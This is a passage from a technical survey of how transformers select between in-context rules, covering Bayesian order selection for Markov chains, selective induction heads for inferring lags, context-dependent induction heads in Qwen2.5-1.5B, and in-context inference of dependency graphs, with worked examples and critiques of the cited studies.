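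A network with six layers of six heads, trained on sequences of 300 tokens, used bigram statistics on order-1 sequences and tetragram statistics on order-3 sequences. A two-layer network learned the same distinction between orders 1 and 2. In a later test with prompts of 300 tokens, the second-closest statistics were about 2.6 times as far from the network's prediction as the closest on order-1 sequences, and 2.1 times as far on order-3 sequences. The network also stayed close to the bigram statistics on short order-1 prompts, which separate the two rules best because the tetragram estimates are still noisy.

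### What free parameters cost

Deora and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule. The network doesn't know the table behind the prompt, so the likelihood of an order is an average over all tables of that order, weighted by how often each occurs in training. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood:

p(X | s) = ∫ p(X | θ, s) p(θ | s) dθ,

where X is the prompt, s the order and θ the table.

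Only tables close to the best-fitting one contribute much to the average. After T transitions, the data determine each free parameter to within a margin proportional to 1/√T, so the share of tables that fit well shrinks by this factor for every parameter. With d parameters, the average is roughly the best table's likelihood times T^(−d/2). In logarithms,

log p(X | s) ≈ log p(X | best table of order s) − (d/2) · log T.

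With V possible tokens, an order-s table has one row for each of the V^s histories. Each row has V − 1 free probabilities, because the row must sum to 1. For three tokens and 200 transitions, the penalties are as follows.

| Order | Rows | Free parameters | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 47.7 |
| 3 | 27 | 54 | 143.1 |

The penalty for order 2 is thus about 32 nats larger than for order 1. If the data come from an order-1 chain, the order-2 table improves the fit by only about 6 nats, by matching chance fluctuations, so the simpler rule scores better. If the data come from an order-2 chain, the gain in fit grows in proportion to T, while the penalty grows only with log T. By this approximation, order 2 overtakes order 1 at 200 transitions if it fits each token better by 0.16 nats on average. Between rules with equally large tables, such as two lags,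 the penalties cancel.

The approximation exaggerates the penalty at this length because it leaves out terms that do not grow with T. When all possible rows are equally likely in advance, as in these experiments, there is an exact formula, in which a row whose three tokens occurred a, b and c times contributes a factor of 2 · a! · b! · c! / (a + b + c + 2)!. In a sequence of 189 transitions where each of the 27 possible three-token stretches occurs seven times, the best tables of orders 1 and 2 fit equally well. The approximation puts order 1 ahead by about 31 nats, while the exact lead is 10.5 nats, or odds of about 37,000 to 1 for the simpler rule. The two figures differ mostly because each order-2 row has only 21 transitions of its own, not 189.

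A network that keeps a running score of each order's past forecasts doesn't need to compute the penalty for complexity separately, because the score already includes it. An order-2 predictor has nine rows to learn, each starting with a forecast of one third for each token, while an order-1 predictor has only three. The order-2 predictor therefore makes more poor forecasts early on, which worsen its score.

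*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to training and concludes that the ordinary next-token objective already rewards simple models of the prompt, as well as accurate ones. The next-token loss over a sequence equals the length of a compressed message in which a predictor fitted to the earlier items encodes each new one. A predictor that needs little data to become accurate produces a short message.

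### Two regressions that fit every example

Deora and colleagues also built nested rules from noiseless linear functions. Complex functions used all d input numbers, and simple ones used only the first d/2. They trained 12-layer transformers with eight heads per layer on equal shares of both, with d set to 10 or 20. For comparison, they ran least squares on all the inputs and on only the first half. When several sets of weights fitted the examples exactly, they took the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

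When a prompt contains at least d/2 but fewer than d examples of a simple function, both versions of least squares fit every example exactly but usually give different predictions for a new input. Over 2,000 test prompts, the network's predictions were clearly closer to those of the restricted version. On complex functions, they followed the full version. Deora and colleagues raised the number of active inputs in steps during training. Without this schedule, the network developed the same preference for the simple solution but took much longer.

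Although both classes fit equally well here, the data are more likely under the simple one. With d = 10, five examples determine the five weights of a simple function, and the sixth example tests them. A function with ten random weights passes that test with probability zero, so the exact posterior gives the complex class zero probability from the sixth example on. This argument is simpler and gives a stronger result than that of Deora and colleagues, who compare the two classes' probability densities for the outputs and find a ratio that grows very quickly with d. Those densities refer to spaces of different dimension, so their ratio can't be read directly as odds.

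### Other explanations for the preference

Transformers might favour simple rules whatever data they train on. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) discusses a tendency of gradient-based training to find simple functions, and formalises it as a preference for short descriptions of the data. Transformers also tend to learn simple statistics first. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), transformers trained on order-1 Markov chains learned in stages, picking up overall token frequencies before bigram statistics. Neither finding concerns how a trained network chooses between two rules for a given prompt.

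To test for a built-in preference for simpler rules, Deora and colleagues trained networks only on complex chains. When given order-1 sequences, these networks kept using order-3 or order-2 statistics, depending on their training. A regression network trained only on complex functions likewise kept using full least squares on simple ones. A general bias towards simplicity should have appeared in these tests too. Bayesian selection predicts these results, because a class that never occurred in training has a prior probability of zero.

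An experiment by Feder and Urbanke shows the opposite restriction. They trained a transformer on 64 symbols that each stood for a pair, with each half of the pair following its own chain. They then shuffled the symbols' labels, which destroyed this structure. A full 64-by-64 table could still have described the new sequences, but the network kept fitting two separate chains. In one version of the test, its loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.309 bits per token above that of a predictor given the source, compared with 2.299 bits above for a Bayesian predictor restricted to the training family.

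Deora and colleagues varied the share of order-1 sequences in training from 10% to 90%. Even when that share was very low, the network learned to use bigram statistics on order-1 prompts. If it had fallen back on the more common class, it would have used tetragram statistics. A Bayesian selector also favors the simple rule here, because a 10% prior lowers that rule's log odds by only 2.2 nats, far less than the penalty for the complex rule's extra parameters on a long prompt.

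The mixture mattered more when it contained mostly order-1 sequences. As their share grew, the network took longer to learn tetragram statistics, and in the most uneven mixtures it used something close to bigrams even on order-3 prompts. The prior is again too weak to explain this on long prompts. Larger batches, which contain more order-3 sequences per training step, reduced the problem, so the network had probably not learned the tetragram rule properly. The smallest six-layer network also learned bigram but not tetragram statistics, even from a balanced mixture. In both cases, a network can appear to prefer the simpler rule because it has not learned the complex one well.

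The back-off circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues can use short histories without computing any marginal likelihood. It gives more weight to partial matches when full matches are rare. But the weights depend only on how many matches of each kind occur, not on how well each order has predicted the next token. In an order-1 chain over three tokens, full two-token matches are usually plentiful after 200 tokens, so this circuit would still rely on them. Back-off alone therefore cannot explain why the two-layer network uses bigrams on order-1 sequences and trigrams on order-2 sequences of the same length.

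A cruder rule would be to use the smallest class that the prompt has not contradicted. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* tests this idea with two classes of functions on 16 symbols. The simple class contains functions that swap symbols in pairs, so that if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3. The complex class contains every one-to-one function. With equal priors, two examples that involve four different symbols raise the probability of the swapping class only to 0.55. If one of those examples sends 3 to 9, the exact Bayesian prediction is that 9 goes to 3 with probability 0.58, whereas the cruder rule would give probability 1. Seeing that 9 does go to 3 raises the probability of the swapping class to 0.95. The class probabilities implied by a trained transformer with 2.8 million parameters differed from the exact ones by 0.004 on average, so it was weighing both classes rather than choosing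 the smallest one that fit.

Another experiment used two classes with no function in common: swaps of two symbols and cycles of three. The average error was about 0.001, so a preference for subsets can't be the whole explanation. But this comparison is easy, because a single reversed query distinguishes the two classes.

Training on both classes does not always teach a network to select the simpler rule. In the same work, a network failed to recognise functions of the form ax + b, modulo 17, among one-to-one functions, although half of the training sequences came from each class. Its class probabilities were off by 0.87 on average, and a network nine times larger did no better. The network failed because it had not learned to compute the evidence for the simpler rule.

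The evidence for exact Bayesian weights is weaker for Markov chains, because Deora and colleagues compared the networks with raw n-gram counts rather than the posterior-weighted mixture. One result is also hard to interpret. A network trained on orders 1 and 3 received order-2 sequences, which only its order-3 class could represent. Its forecasts did not follow bigram statistics, but they were almost equally far from trigram and tetragram statistics. At 300 tokens, each row of the order-3 transition table has about 11 observations on average, so even an ideal order-3 forecast would differ noticeably from the raw tetragram counts.

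### Larger pretrained models

Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 labeled strings of five to seven bits. In one kind of prompt, the labels matched both the first bit and the majority of three chosen bits, but the two rules gave different labels for the final query. Across 50 prompts, GPT-4 mostly answered with the first bit. Copying a bit is simpler than taking a majority, but the first position also stands out. A test with a less prominent bit would show whether simplicity or position mattered more.

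In the other kind of prompt, the labels followed the majority and always differed from the first bit. GPT-4 then agreed more often with the majority rule, which Deora and colleagues take as evidence that it can use the complex rule when the examples require it. But because the labels are binary, "flip the first bit" also explains every example and gives the same answer as the majority rule on the query, so the experiment cannot show that GPT-4 learned the majority rule. The two original rules are not nested either, since a majority of three different bits cannot reproduce the first bit.

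Language models do less well on tests where the exact posterior is known. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* tests five models released in 2024 and 2025 on the swapping task. Their probabilities moved in the right direction as the number of examples grew, but the average error in the class probability ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4o to 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are rough because the researchers estimated the probabilities from 20 samples or from the five most likely tokens. There was also no reason to expect the models' probabilities to reflect a prior in which half of all functions swap symbols in pairs.

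*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the large version of Chronos, a pretrained forecasting model, favoured simple continuations of a series more consistently than smaller versions. The study did not control the training data, so this result does not distinguish a built-in bias from a prior learned from that data.

A model that prefers simpler rules when predicting the next token may not prefer them when writing explanations. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave seven language models facts about invented categories and asked for hypotheses to explain some observations. If the observations were that several rats and squirrels are mammals, "all rodents are mammals" would explain them more simply than separate statements about rats and squirrels. The models often gave hypotheses that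 explained everything but were not the simplest. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B, but they too found a valid explanation more often than the simplest one.

### The missing circuit

Deora and colleagues matched the networks' behaviour to a Bayesian account but did not identify a circuit that selects between the rules. They constructed one part of the computation by hand, a two-layer attention-only transformer that computes the full table of bigram frequencies. Its first layer is a previous-token head. Its second layer has one head for each possible token, and each head averages over everything that followed its token. The construction does not compute the likelihoods, compare the orders or switch from one set of statistics to another.

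The construction needs 27 heads in its second layer when extended to order 3 with a three-token vocabulary. The trained network that handled order-3 chains had six heads per layer, so it cannot contain the circuit in that form. Keeping running scores would require fewer heads, since one head per order could make the forecasts and later layers could add up the scores. LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention, also learned to tell the orders apart, though they needed far more capacity than transformers. Attention therefore seems to make the selection easier to learn, but it isn't necessary.

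## Choosing how far back to look: selective induction heads

For regression methods and nested Markov chains, researchers have matched a network's behaviour to a selection rule without finding the circuit that applies it. They have come much closer in a simpler case, where the rules differ only in lag, the number of steps back to the token that the next one depends on. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion wrote down a complete set of weights for choosing the lag and compared it, layer by layer, with trained networks.

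### One transition table, several lags

A chain of lag 3 consists of three ordinary Markov chains that alternate. Tokens 1, 4, 7 and so on form one chain, tokens 2, 5, 8 another and tokens 3, 6, 9 the last, and no chain affects the others. D'Angelo and colleagues call such sequences interleaved Markov chains. With lag k, the probability that token t is b depends only on token t − k:

P(x_t = b | all earlier tokens) = P*(x_{t−k}, b),

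where P* is a table of transition probabilities with one row for each possible earlier token. Every sequence uses the same table, so a network can store it in its weights. Only the lag changes. For each sequence, the researchers drew it at random from a short list, such as 1, 2 and 3, with equal probability. They drew the first few tokens, up to the largest lag on the list, independently from the chain's long-run token frequencies, so these tokens contain no evidence about the lag.

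Nothing in the sequence marks its lag, so the network has to infer it. The best possible forecast is again the Bayesian average over the lags.

A network could also ignore the list and treat the sequence as an ordinary chain of order 3, estimating from the prompt how often each token follows each stretch of three. That would need far more text, because five possible tokens give 625 combinations of three tokens and a successor, and the training sequences had only 128 tokens. If the lags run up to five, there are 15,625 combinations.

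Earlier studies kept the lag fixed and varied the table of transition probabilities. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, each token depends on the one just before it, and each sequence has its own random table. The trained two-layer networks use an induction head that averages over all earlier successors of the current token, which gives the bigram statistics. If token a has had N successors so far and c of them were b, the best estimate of the probability that b follows a is (c + 1) / (N + V), where V is the number of possible tokens. With relative position codes, the first layer favoured looking back an odd number of steps for part of training, although only one step was useful. By the end of training, it looked back exactly one step on every sequence.

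In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) allowed more general structures. In their main task, a fixed graph gives each position at most one parent, an earlier position on which its token depends. All sequences share the graph, but each has a new random table. In the trained networks, the first layer encoded the graph, so each position attended to its parent. The second layer averaged all tokens whose parent matched the current token. Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds this solution in a simplified model. The training signal for attending to an earlier position is strongest for the true parent, because no other earlier token carries as much information about the current one.

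In both studies, the weights determine where to look, and the prompt supplies what tends to follow. D'Angelo and colleagues reversed these roles. A fixed attention pattern cannot solve their task because the right position to read from differs from sequence to sequence.

### A transformer with separate storage

The construction uses a disentangled transformer, a variant whose internal contents are easier to read. An ordinary layer adds its output to the residual stream, where contributions from different heads can overlap, but a disentangled layer appends its output so that each head's result stays in its own block. The model has no MLPs. Its input vector has one block for the token and one for the position, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Nichani and colleagues proved that disentangled transformers are equivalent to ordinary attention-only transformers.

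The separate storage makes the vectors long. With five possible tokens and 128 positions, the input vector has 133 numbers. It grows to 266 after a first layer with one head, 1,064 after a second layer with three heads and 2,128 after a final layer with one head.

### The three layers

Suppose the prompt has ten tokens and the possible lags are 1, 2 and 3.

The first layer measures how well each lag predicts each token. Position i gives an earlier position j the attention score log P*(x_j, x_i). The layer adds a large constant if the distance i − j is a lag on the list and subtracts it otherwise. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns the logarithms back into probabilities. The constant removes all weight from distances that are not on the list and cancels out among the others. The weight on the token k steps back is therefore

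q(i, k) = P*(x_{i−k}, x_i) / Σ P*(x_{i−l}, x_i), with the sum over all lags l on the list.

If the current token has probability 0.4 under lag 1, 0.1 under lag 2 and 0.3 under lag 3, the weights are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. Bayes' rule would give the same posterior if this token were the only evidence.

The head copies the position marks of the tokens it reads, in proportion to these weights. This puts q(i, k) in slot i − k of the new block, as shown below for the last four tokens.

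| Token | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 | Slot 7 | Slot 8 | Slot 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | | | | lag 3 | lag 2 | lag 1 |
| 9 | | | lag 3 | lag 2 | lag 1 | |
| 8 | | lag 3 | lag 2 | lag 1 | | |
| 7 | lag 3 | lag 2 | lag 1 | | | |

The second layer gathers these scores at the current position. If one head averaged tokens 10 and 9, slot 8 would mix a lag-2 score with a lag-1 score, and the construction could not separate them. Tokens three steps apart, such as 10 and 7, use different slots, so one head at position 10 averages tokens 10, 7 and 4, another averages 9 and 6, and the last averages 8 and 5. Together, these heads, which select tokens by position alone, collect the scores of all seven tokens that carry evidence.

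A list of consecutive lags needs one such head per lag, but a list with gaps can need more. Lags 1 and 3 need two heads in this scheme, but lags 1, 3 and 4 need four, because the heads have to space the tokens as if lag 2 were also possible.

The third layer selects which earlier token to read. To predict token 11, it should read token 10 if the lag is 1, token 9 if it is 2 and token 8 if it is 3, so the attention score at each of these positions must reflect the total evidence for the corresponding lag. Position 10 holds all the evidence, but each block contains scores for every lag. In the first head's block, for example, the lag-3 scores are in slots 1, 4 and 7.

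Position 8 provides the means of selecting them. Its own second-layer output records which positions its first head attended to, namely 5 and 8. The third layer's attention matrix shifts this record back by one step and repeats it every three steps, which produces a mask over slots 1, 4 and 7. In the worked example that D'Angelo and colleagues print, the first head then contributes

(β / 3) · (q(4, 3) + q(7, 3) + q(10, 3))

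to the attention score at position 8. The other two heads add the remaining lag-3 scores in the same way. The constant β determines how sharply the final softmax favours the leading lag.

The attention head copies the tokens at the three positions in proportion to their weights, and the output layer replaces each copied token with its row of the stored table P*. An ordinary induction head raises the probability of the token it copies. Here, the head copies the token that the next token depends on, and the model uses P* to predict the next token.

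Together, the three layers form a selective induction head, which uses a score accumulated over the text to choose the position to copy from.

### The weights in the two-lag example

For a prompt of T tokens and a largest lag of m, the construction gives lag k the weight

w(k) = exp(β · Q(k)) / Σ exp(β · Q(l)), with the sum over all lags l,

where Q(k) is the average of q(i, k) over tokens m + 1 to T. The match is only approximate for short prompts, because the second-layer heads average over slightly different numbers of tokens.

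In the earlier example with lags 1 and 2, each token repeats the relevant earlier token with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. In A B A B A B, every token from the third onwards has probability 0.1 under lag 1 and 0.9 under lag 2. These probabilities add up to one, so Q(1) is 0.1 and Q(2) is 0.9. The weight on lag 2 is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8β)), which is 0.69 for β = 1, 0.982 for β = 5 and practically 1 for β = 100. With β = 100, the head copies the A at position 5, and the network predicts another A with probability 0.9.

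The formula gives the same weights after only A B A, because Q is an average and the average has not changed. The Bayesian posterior on lag 2, however, rises from 0.9 after A B A to 0.9998 after the longer sequence. With β = 100, the circuit puts nearly all its weight on lag 2 after a single informative token and gives the next step of the alternation a probability of 0.9, while the ideal forecast is 0.82. With β = 1, its forecast stays at 0.65 however long the alternation continues. β would have to grow with the number of tokens to follow the posterior at every length.

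On typical sequences, some tokens do not distinguish between the lags. Each lag scores 0.5 on these tokens, which narrows the gap between the averages. In a long lag-2 sequence, the averages approach 0.66 for lag 2 and 0.34 for lag 1. In a long lag-1 sequence, they approach 0.532 for lag 1 and 0.468 for lag 2. Because this second gap is so small, the circuit needs a large β to favour the correct lag strongly. It would give lag 1 only 65% of the weight with β = 10, compared with 99.8% with β = 100. D'Angelo and colleagues observed that trained networks do learn large values of β, which make the third layer attend almost entirely to one position. When they tested the formula with β from 1 to 100, its predictions matched those of the most likely lag once β was large.

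### Where the score and the likelihood disagree

The circuit adds normalised probabilities, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies the unnormalised ones, so the two can favour different lags. For example, if four tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.001 under lag 1, and 0.2 each under lag 2, the circuit favours lag 1 and Bayes' rule favours lag 2.

| Lag | Score for each of the first three tokens | Score for the last token | Total score | Likelihood |
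|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.005 | 2.255 | 0.000216 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.995 | 1.745 | 0.0016 |

The circuit's total is higher for lag 1, but the likelihood favours lag 2 by 7.4 to 1. In log-probability, each of the first three tokens favours lag 1 by 1.1 nats, and the last favours lag 2 by 5.3. Each token can change the difference between the circuit's totals for two lags by at most 1, so one very improbable token cannot outweigh three moderately favourable ones. With β = 100, the circuit would give lag 1 about 340,000 times as much weight as lag 2.

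This limit could help on text with occasional corrupted tokens, where a single impossible transition would otherwise permanently rule out the true lag. But the training sequences contain no such errors, so the likelihood gives the better answer on these four tokens.

The normalisation comes from the softmax in the first layer. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) interpret the same kind of score as one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method.

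### Why they agree on long sequences

The pattern in the four-token example would be very unlikely to persist over a long sequence. If lag 1 were true, a token with probability 0.001 would rarely appear, and if lag 2 were true, a token with probability 0.2 would not keep appearing three times out of four. Over a long sequence, the average log-probability per token under each lag settles near its expected value, which is never higher for a wrong lag than for the true one. The likelihood therefore eventually identifies the true lag whenever the lags give different forecasts.

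For the circuit to succeed too, the true lag must have the highest expected normalised score. Claim 1 of D'Angelo and colleagues is that, in a chain of lag k, the expected value of q(i, k) is at least as high as that of q(i, r) for every other lag r on the list. If it is strictly higher, the circuit finds the true lag on a long enough sequence. They proved the claim for several special cases, but not in general.

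With only two lags, it holds for every transition table. Let p(b) be the probability of token b under the true lag and r(b) its probability under the other one, given the tokens seen so far. The expected scores are Σ p(b)² / (p(b) + r(b)) for the true lag and Σ p(b)r(b) / (p(b) + r(b)) for the other. D'Angelo and colleagues compare the two sums with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since p and r each add up to one, the difference also equals

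½ Σ (p(b) − r(b))² / (p(b) + r(b)),

which is never negative and is zero only if the two lags give identical forecasts.

A third lag breaks this argument because its probability also enters the denominator. Suppose the next token is almost certain to be A or B, and the true lag gives A a probability of 0.6, while two wrong lags give it 0.4 and 0.99. When A appears, the true lag would normally gain its advantage, but the 0.99 in the denominator reduces the scores of the other two lags. The expected score is then about 0.34 for the true lag and 0.36 for the wrong lag that gives A 0.4. Claim 1 can therefore fail for a particular set of earlier tokens, and it can hold only as an average over all the sets that occur.

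D'Angelo and colleagues proved that this average comes out right when the earlier tokens at the different lags are independent of each other. Any two of these tokens are then equally likely to occur in either order, so the cases that favour the wrong lag are at least offset by the cases with the two tokens swapped. In an interleaved chain of lag k, two tokens are independent unless the distance between them is a multiple of k. For the list 1, 2, 3, the proof therefore covers sequences whose true lag is 3, but not 1 or 2. For the list 3, 5, 7, which they also used, it covers all three lags.

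They note that similar techniques work for symmetric transition tables. They also prove the inequality for unnormalised probabilities, but softmax attention always normalises.

To test the general claim, they chose 12 lags between 1 and 30 and generated 1,000 random transition tables. For each table and lag, they averaged the last token's normalised scores over 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens. The true lag had the highest average every time. This suggests that failures are unlikely for typical tables, though random sampling could miss a table with unusual structure.

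### What trained networks learned

D'Angelo and colleagues trained disentangled and standard attention-only transformers to predict the next token in 128-token sequences with five possible tokens, using a fresh batch of 256 sequences at every step. The lists of lags included {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3}. At every point in the sequence, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each forecast and the true distribution of the next token. They compared the transformers with the hand-built network with β = 100, the exact Bayesian average, and a predictor that always uses the lag with the highest likelihood.

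With enough heads, the hand-built network matched the maximum-likelihood predictor. Trained three-layer networks of both types also matched it. So in practice the score agrees with the likelihood on sequences of this length, including for lists that the proofs of Claim 1 do not fully cover.

In experiments, two-layer networks failed on lags 1, 2 and 3, whether each layer had one head or three. D'Angelo and colleagues did not prove that two layers are insufficient, but the construction suggests why a third helps. One layer compares each token with its possible predecessors, another collects the results, and a third uses them to select which position to read. Using more than three layers did not improve performance.

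With five lags, adding heads to the second layer improved forecasts until there were five heads, and adding more made no difference. This fits the construction, in which five heads are enough to collect all the evidence.

The attention maps gave more direct evidence. For lags 3, 5 and 7, the trained networks' first- and third-layer maps were nearly identical to the construction's. In the first layer, the trained attention scores were proportional to the logarithms of the transition probabilities, as the construction requires. When the researchers trained a network on lags 1, 2 and 3 and tested it on sequences of each lag, the third layer shifted its attention to the position for the correct lag. The second layer showed diagonal stripes similar to the construction's, which mark heads that select tokens by distance, but its maps differed somewhat. D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the difference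 to the many ways of packing the scores without overlap.

The first-layer match is strong evidence because it covers the size of the attention scores as well as their location. The third-layer match shows where the network attends but not how it computes the scores that direct its attention there. Prompts like the four-token example, where the sum of normalised scores and the likelihood favour different lags, could show whether the network adds up normalised scores. Activation patching between runs with different lags could test whether the second layer's output carries the evidence. D'Angelo and colleagues report neither test.

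### How one head does the work of several

Under the construction, a network with one head in the second layer should lose much of the evidence. For lags 1, 2 and 3, that head collects scores from only 42 of the 125 informative tokens in a 128-token sequence. The hand-built one-head network performs worse, as expected, but trained one-head networks outperformed it. They must combine the scores more efficiently, but D'Angelo and colleagues could not work out how.

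There is an efficient one-head solution for two lags. With lags 1 and 3, the second-layer head collects the scores of tokens 10, 9, 6 and 5 at position 10, and those of tokens 8, 7 and 4 at position 8. The third layer then chooses between these two positions. At position 10, the network computes how far the lag-1 scores exceed the lag-3 scores, and at position 8 it computes the reverse. A softmax over two options depends only on the difference between their scores, so the choice uses all seven tokens.

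With three lags, the three candidate positions together also hold the whole history, even if each position uses only one head. Trained networks may use this, but the two-lag solution does not carry over directly because choosing among three lags takes more than one comparison.

On the list {1, 3}, trained networks' predictions early in the sequence were also closer to the Bayesian average than to the maximum-likelihood predictor. The construction with a fixed, large β doesn't reproduce this because it favors a single lag too strongly too early, so the trained networks seem to adjust how strongly they favor one lag over another.

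In networks with one, two or three second-layer heads for five lags, attention maps still showed the first layer comparing tokens, the second collecting evidence and the third selecting a position. However, the second layer seemed to store several scores on top of each other in a way that the researchers could not interpret. The standard networks need some similar overlap even with enough heads. Some of them matched the best performance while representing each token with only 64 numbers, too few to give each of 128 positions a separate slot.

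D'Angelo and Flammarion later built a three-layer network that needs only one head per layer. Its first layer uses relative position codes to write the score for each lag into a dimension reserved for that lag, so the second layer can average over all tokens without mixing lags. This proves that one head per layer can be enough, but it does not explain how the earlier standard transformers worked with one head, because they used learned codes for absolute positions.

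### Context-dependent induction heads in a language model

D'Angelo and colleagues did not look for their circuit in language models, but related evidence suggests that induction heads in such models choose between several possible positions. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) examined five induction heads in one layer of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times, one head attended mostly to the latest repetition, one to the first, and another about equally to all of them.

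They then scrambled the word order of the third repetition so it no longer helped predict the text, and two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. In another test, they scrambled the phrase in three different ways and presented each version three times in random order, so the same token had different successors in different versions. Most of the heads attended more to successors from earlier copies of the current version. One head attended evenly to all versions during the first three blocks of text and later focused on the matching ones.

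Saanum and Schulz suggest that the heads learn from the prompt, perhaps by using prediction errors. A simpler explanation is that the heads match a longer stretch of the preceding text. Such a head would also become more selective over time, because it can't find a match until one has occurred. The study relied on attention maps from a single phrase and did not intervene on the heads, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

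*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* provides causal evidence for the second explanation. The researchers arranged the same random tokens in several fixed orders and repeated these blocks in random sequence. Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to successors from the correct kind of block, while others in earlier layers attended to successors from any block. A simple classifier could tell from the outputs of certain other heads whether the current block was of the same kind as the previous one, with more than 90% accuracy for some of these heads.

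One of these heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B always attended to the previous token. When the researchers removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token but almost completely lost its preference for the correct kind of block. They suggest that several previous-token heads can pass information along in a chain, which would give later heads access to more of the context. Removing all the heads that strongly encoded the kind of block reduced prediction accuracy much more than removing the same number of random heads. Results were similar in four other language models.

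Matching a longer context differs from the selective circuit for lags. An induction head can apply one fixed rule, preferring the earlier occurrence whose surroundings match best, without scoring competing rules by how well they predicted the text so far. A longer match would not help in the same way in an interleaved Markov chain, because the next token depends on only one earlier token, at an unknown distance.

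Matching exact words cannot explain every case, however. In one prompt, a traveller visits San Antonio, sees the Alamo there, and visits San Francisco. The text returns to the Alamo and ends with "how much I liked San". Neither earlier "San" follows "liked", but a context-sensitive head in Qwen2.5-1.5B attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco". An induction head in an early layer attended about equally to both. The pattern held across 32 test cases built from 16 such texts. To choose the right city in these cases, the model has to use the meaning of the sentence or stored knowledge. The experiment did not trace how that information reaches the induction head.

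## Inferring a dependency graph or a blend of lags

The lag circuit selects one lag from a short list and applies it to the whole sequence. In ordinary text, the relevant earlier word can be at a different distance each time, and several earlier words can matter at once. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave every position its own source token. D'Angelo and Flammarion kept a short list of lags but let all of them contribute to the same sequence, in proportions the network has to infer. Both studies kept the fixed transition table of the single-lag task.

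### A separate parent for every position

In Wei and colleagues' task, a sample is a short sequence of tokens. Each position after the first has one earlier position as its parent. If the parent holds token a, the child position holds token b with probability π(b | a). The parent of position h is equally likely to be any of the h − 1 positions before it. A prompt contains L complete samples that have the same parents, followed by one more sample that the network predicts token by token. The next prompt has different parents.

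Ten positions allow 362,880 different sets of parents, but the network doesn't have to compare them all. The parents are independent of each other, so it can infer each one separately, from at most nine candidates. In Bayes' rule, the factors for all other positions are the same whichever parent position h has, and they cancel. The posterior is

P(parent of h is j | samples) = exp(S(h, j)) / Σ exp(S(h, i)), with the sum over all positions i before h,

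where S(h, j) adds up log π(token at h | token at j) over the L complete samples.

Suppose there are two letters, and a token repeats its parent's letter with probability 0.75. If two candidate parents hold different letters in a sample, the token at h matches one of them, and the sample favours that candidate by 3 to 1. Five such samples that all favour the same candidate give odds of 3⁵, or 243 to 1. If one of the five favours the other candidate, the odds are only 27 to 1. Samples in which both candidates hold the same letter provide no evidence.

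A position late in the sample has more candidates, which lowers the posterior probability of the correct one. Under the table's assumption, each sample divides every other candidate's probability, relative to the correct one's, by 3.

| Complete samples | Odds against each rival | Posterior with one rival | Posterior with eight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
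| 3 | 27 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.996 | 0.97 |

### Fetching, then comparing

Wei and colleagues constructed a two-layer attention-only transformer that computes this posterior. The first layer has one head for each complete sample. Its position codes score how far apart two positions are within a sample and how many samples apart they are. Head k strongly favours the same position k samples back. At position h of the new sample, the heads therefore collect the token at position h from every complete sample, and the network stores these tokens in separate blocks. The same happens at every earlier position. Because the heads use only position, this works before token h is known.

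The second layer compares position h with each candidate j. Its attention matrix contains one copy of log π per sample, arranged so that each block at h is multiplied only with the same sample's block at j. Each token is represented by a vector with a single 1, so the multiplication picks out one entry of log π. Adding these entries over all samples gives an attention score of exactly S(h, j), and the softmax turns the scores into the posterior. The head then reads the new sample's own tokens at the candidate positions, and the output matrix applies the transition table to them.

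The attention weights match Bayes' rule exactly if the first-layer heads focus completely on one position, but the forecast does not quite match. In the trained version, the output matrix holds log-probabilities and a softmax follows, so the network averages the logarithms of the forecasts. If two parents are equally likely and give a letter probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the Bayesian average is 0.7, while this network would output 0.75. The difference vanishes once one parent has nearly all the weight. The theorem guarantees a correct forecast only in that limit, with many samples.

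### What the trained weights contain

Wei and colleagues trained a network with this layout on prompts containing ten complete samples, each with ten tokens from a vocabulary of five. The second layer learned to attend mostly to the true parents. In the first layer, seven of the ten heads learned to fetch the same position from an earlier sample, and the other three learned nothing useful. After 1,024 training steps, the loss on identifying the parent was 0.95 nats, compared with 0.35 for the exact posterior. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 0.39 and 0.71 for the true parent. If each working head fetched a different sample, the network used at most seven of the ten samples, which could explain part of the gap.

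The networks came closer to the Bayesian loss when the researchers fixed the first layer as constructed and trained only the rest of the network. They trained these networks with 1 to 20 samples per prompt and tested them with different numbers of samples. The losses stayed near the Bayesian loss, and networks trained with fewer samples generalised better. This is probably because a few samples rarely identify the right parent conclusively, so errors in the stored table still affect the forecast and training corrects them. With many samples, the network can identify the right parent even if the table is somewhat wrong.

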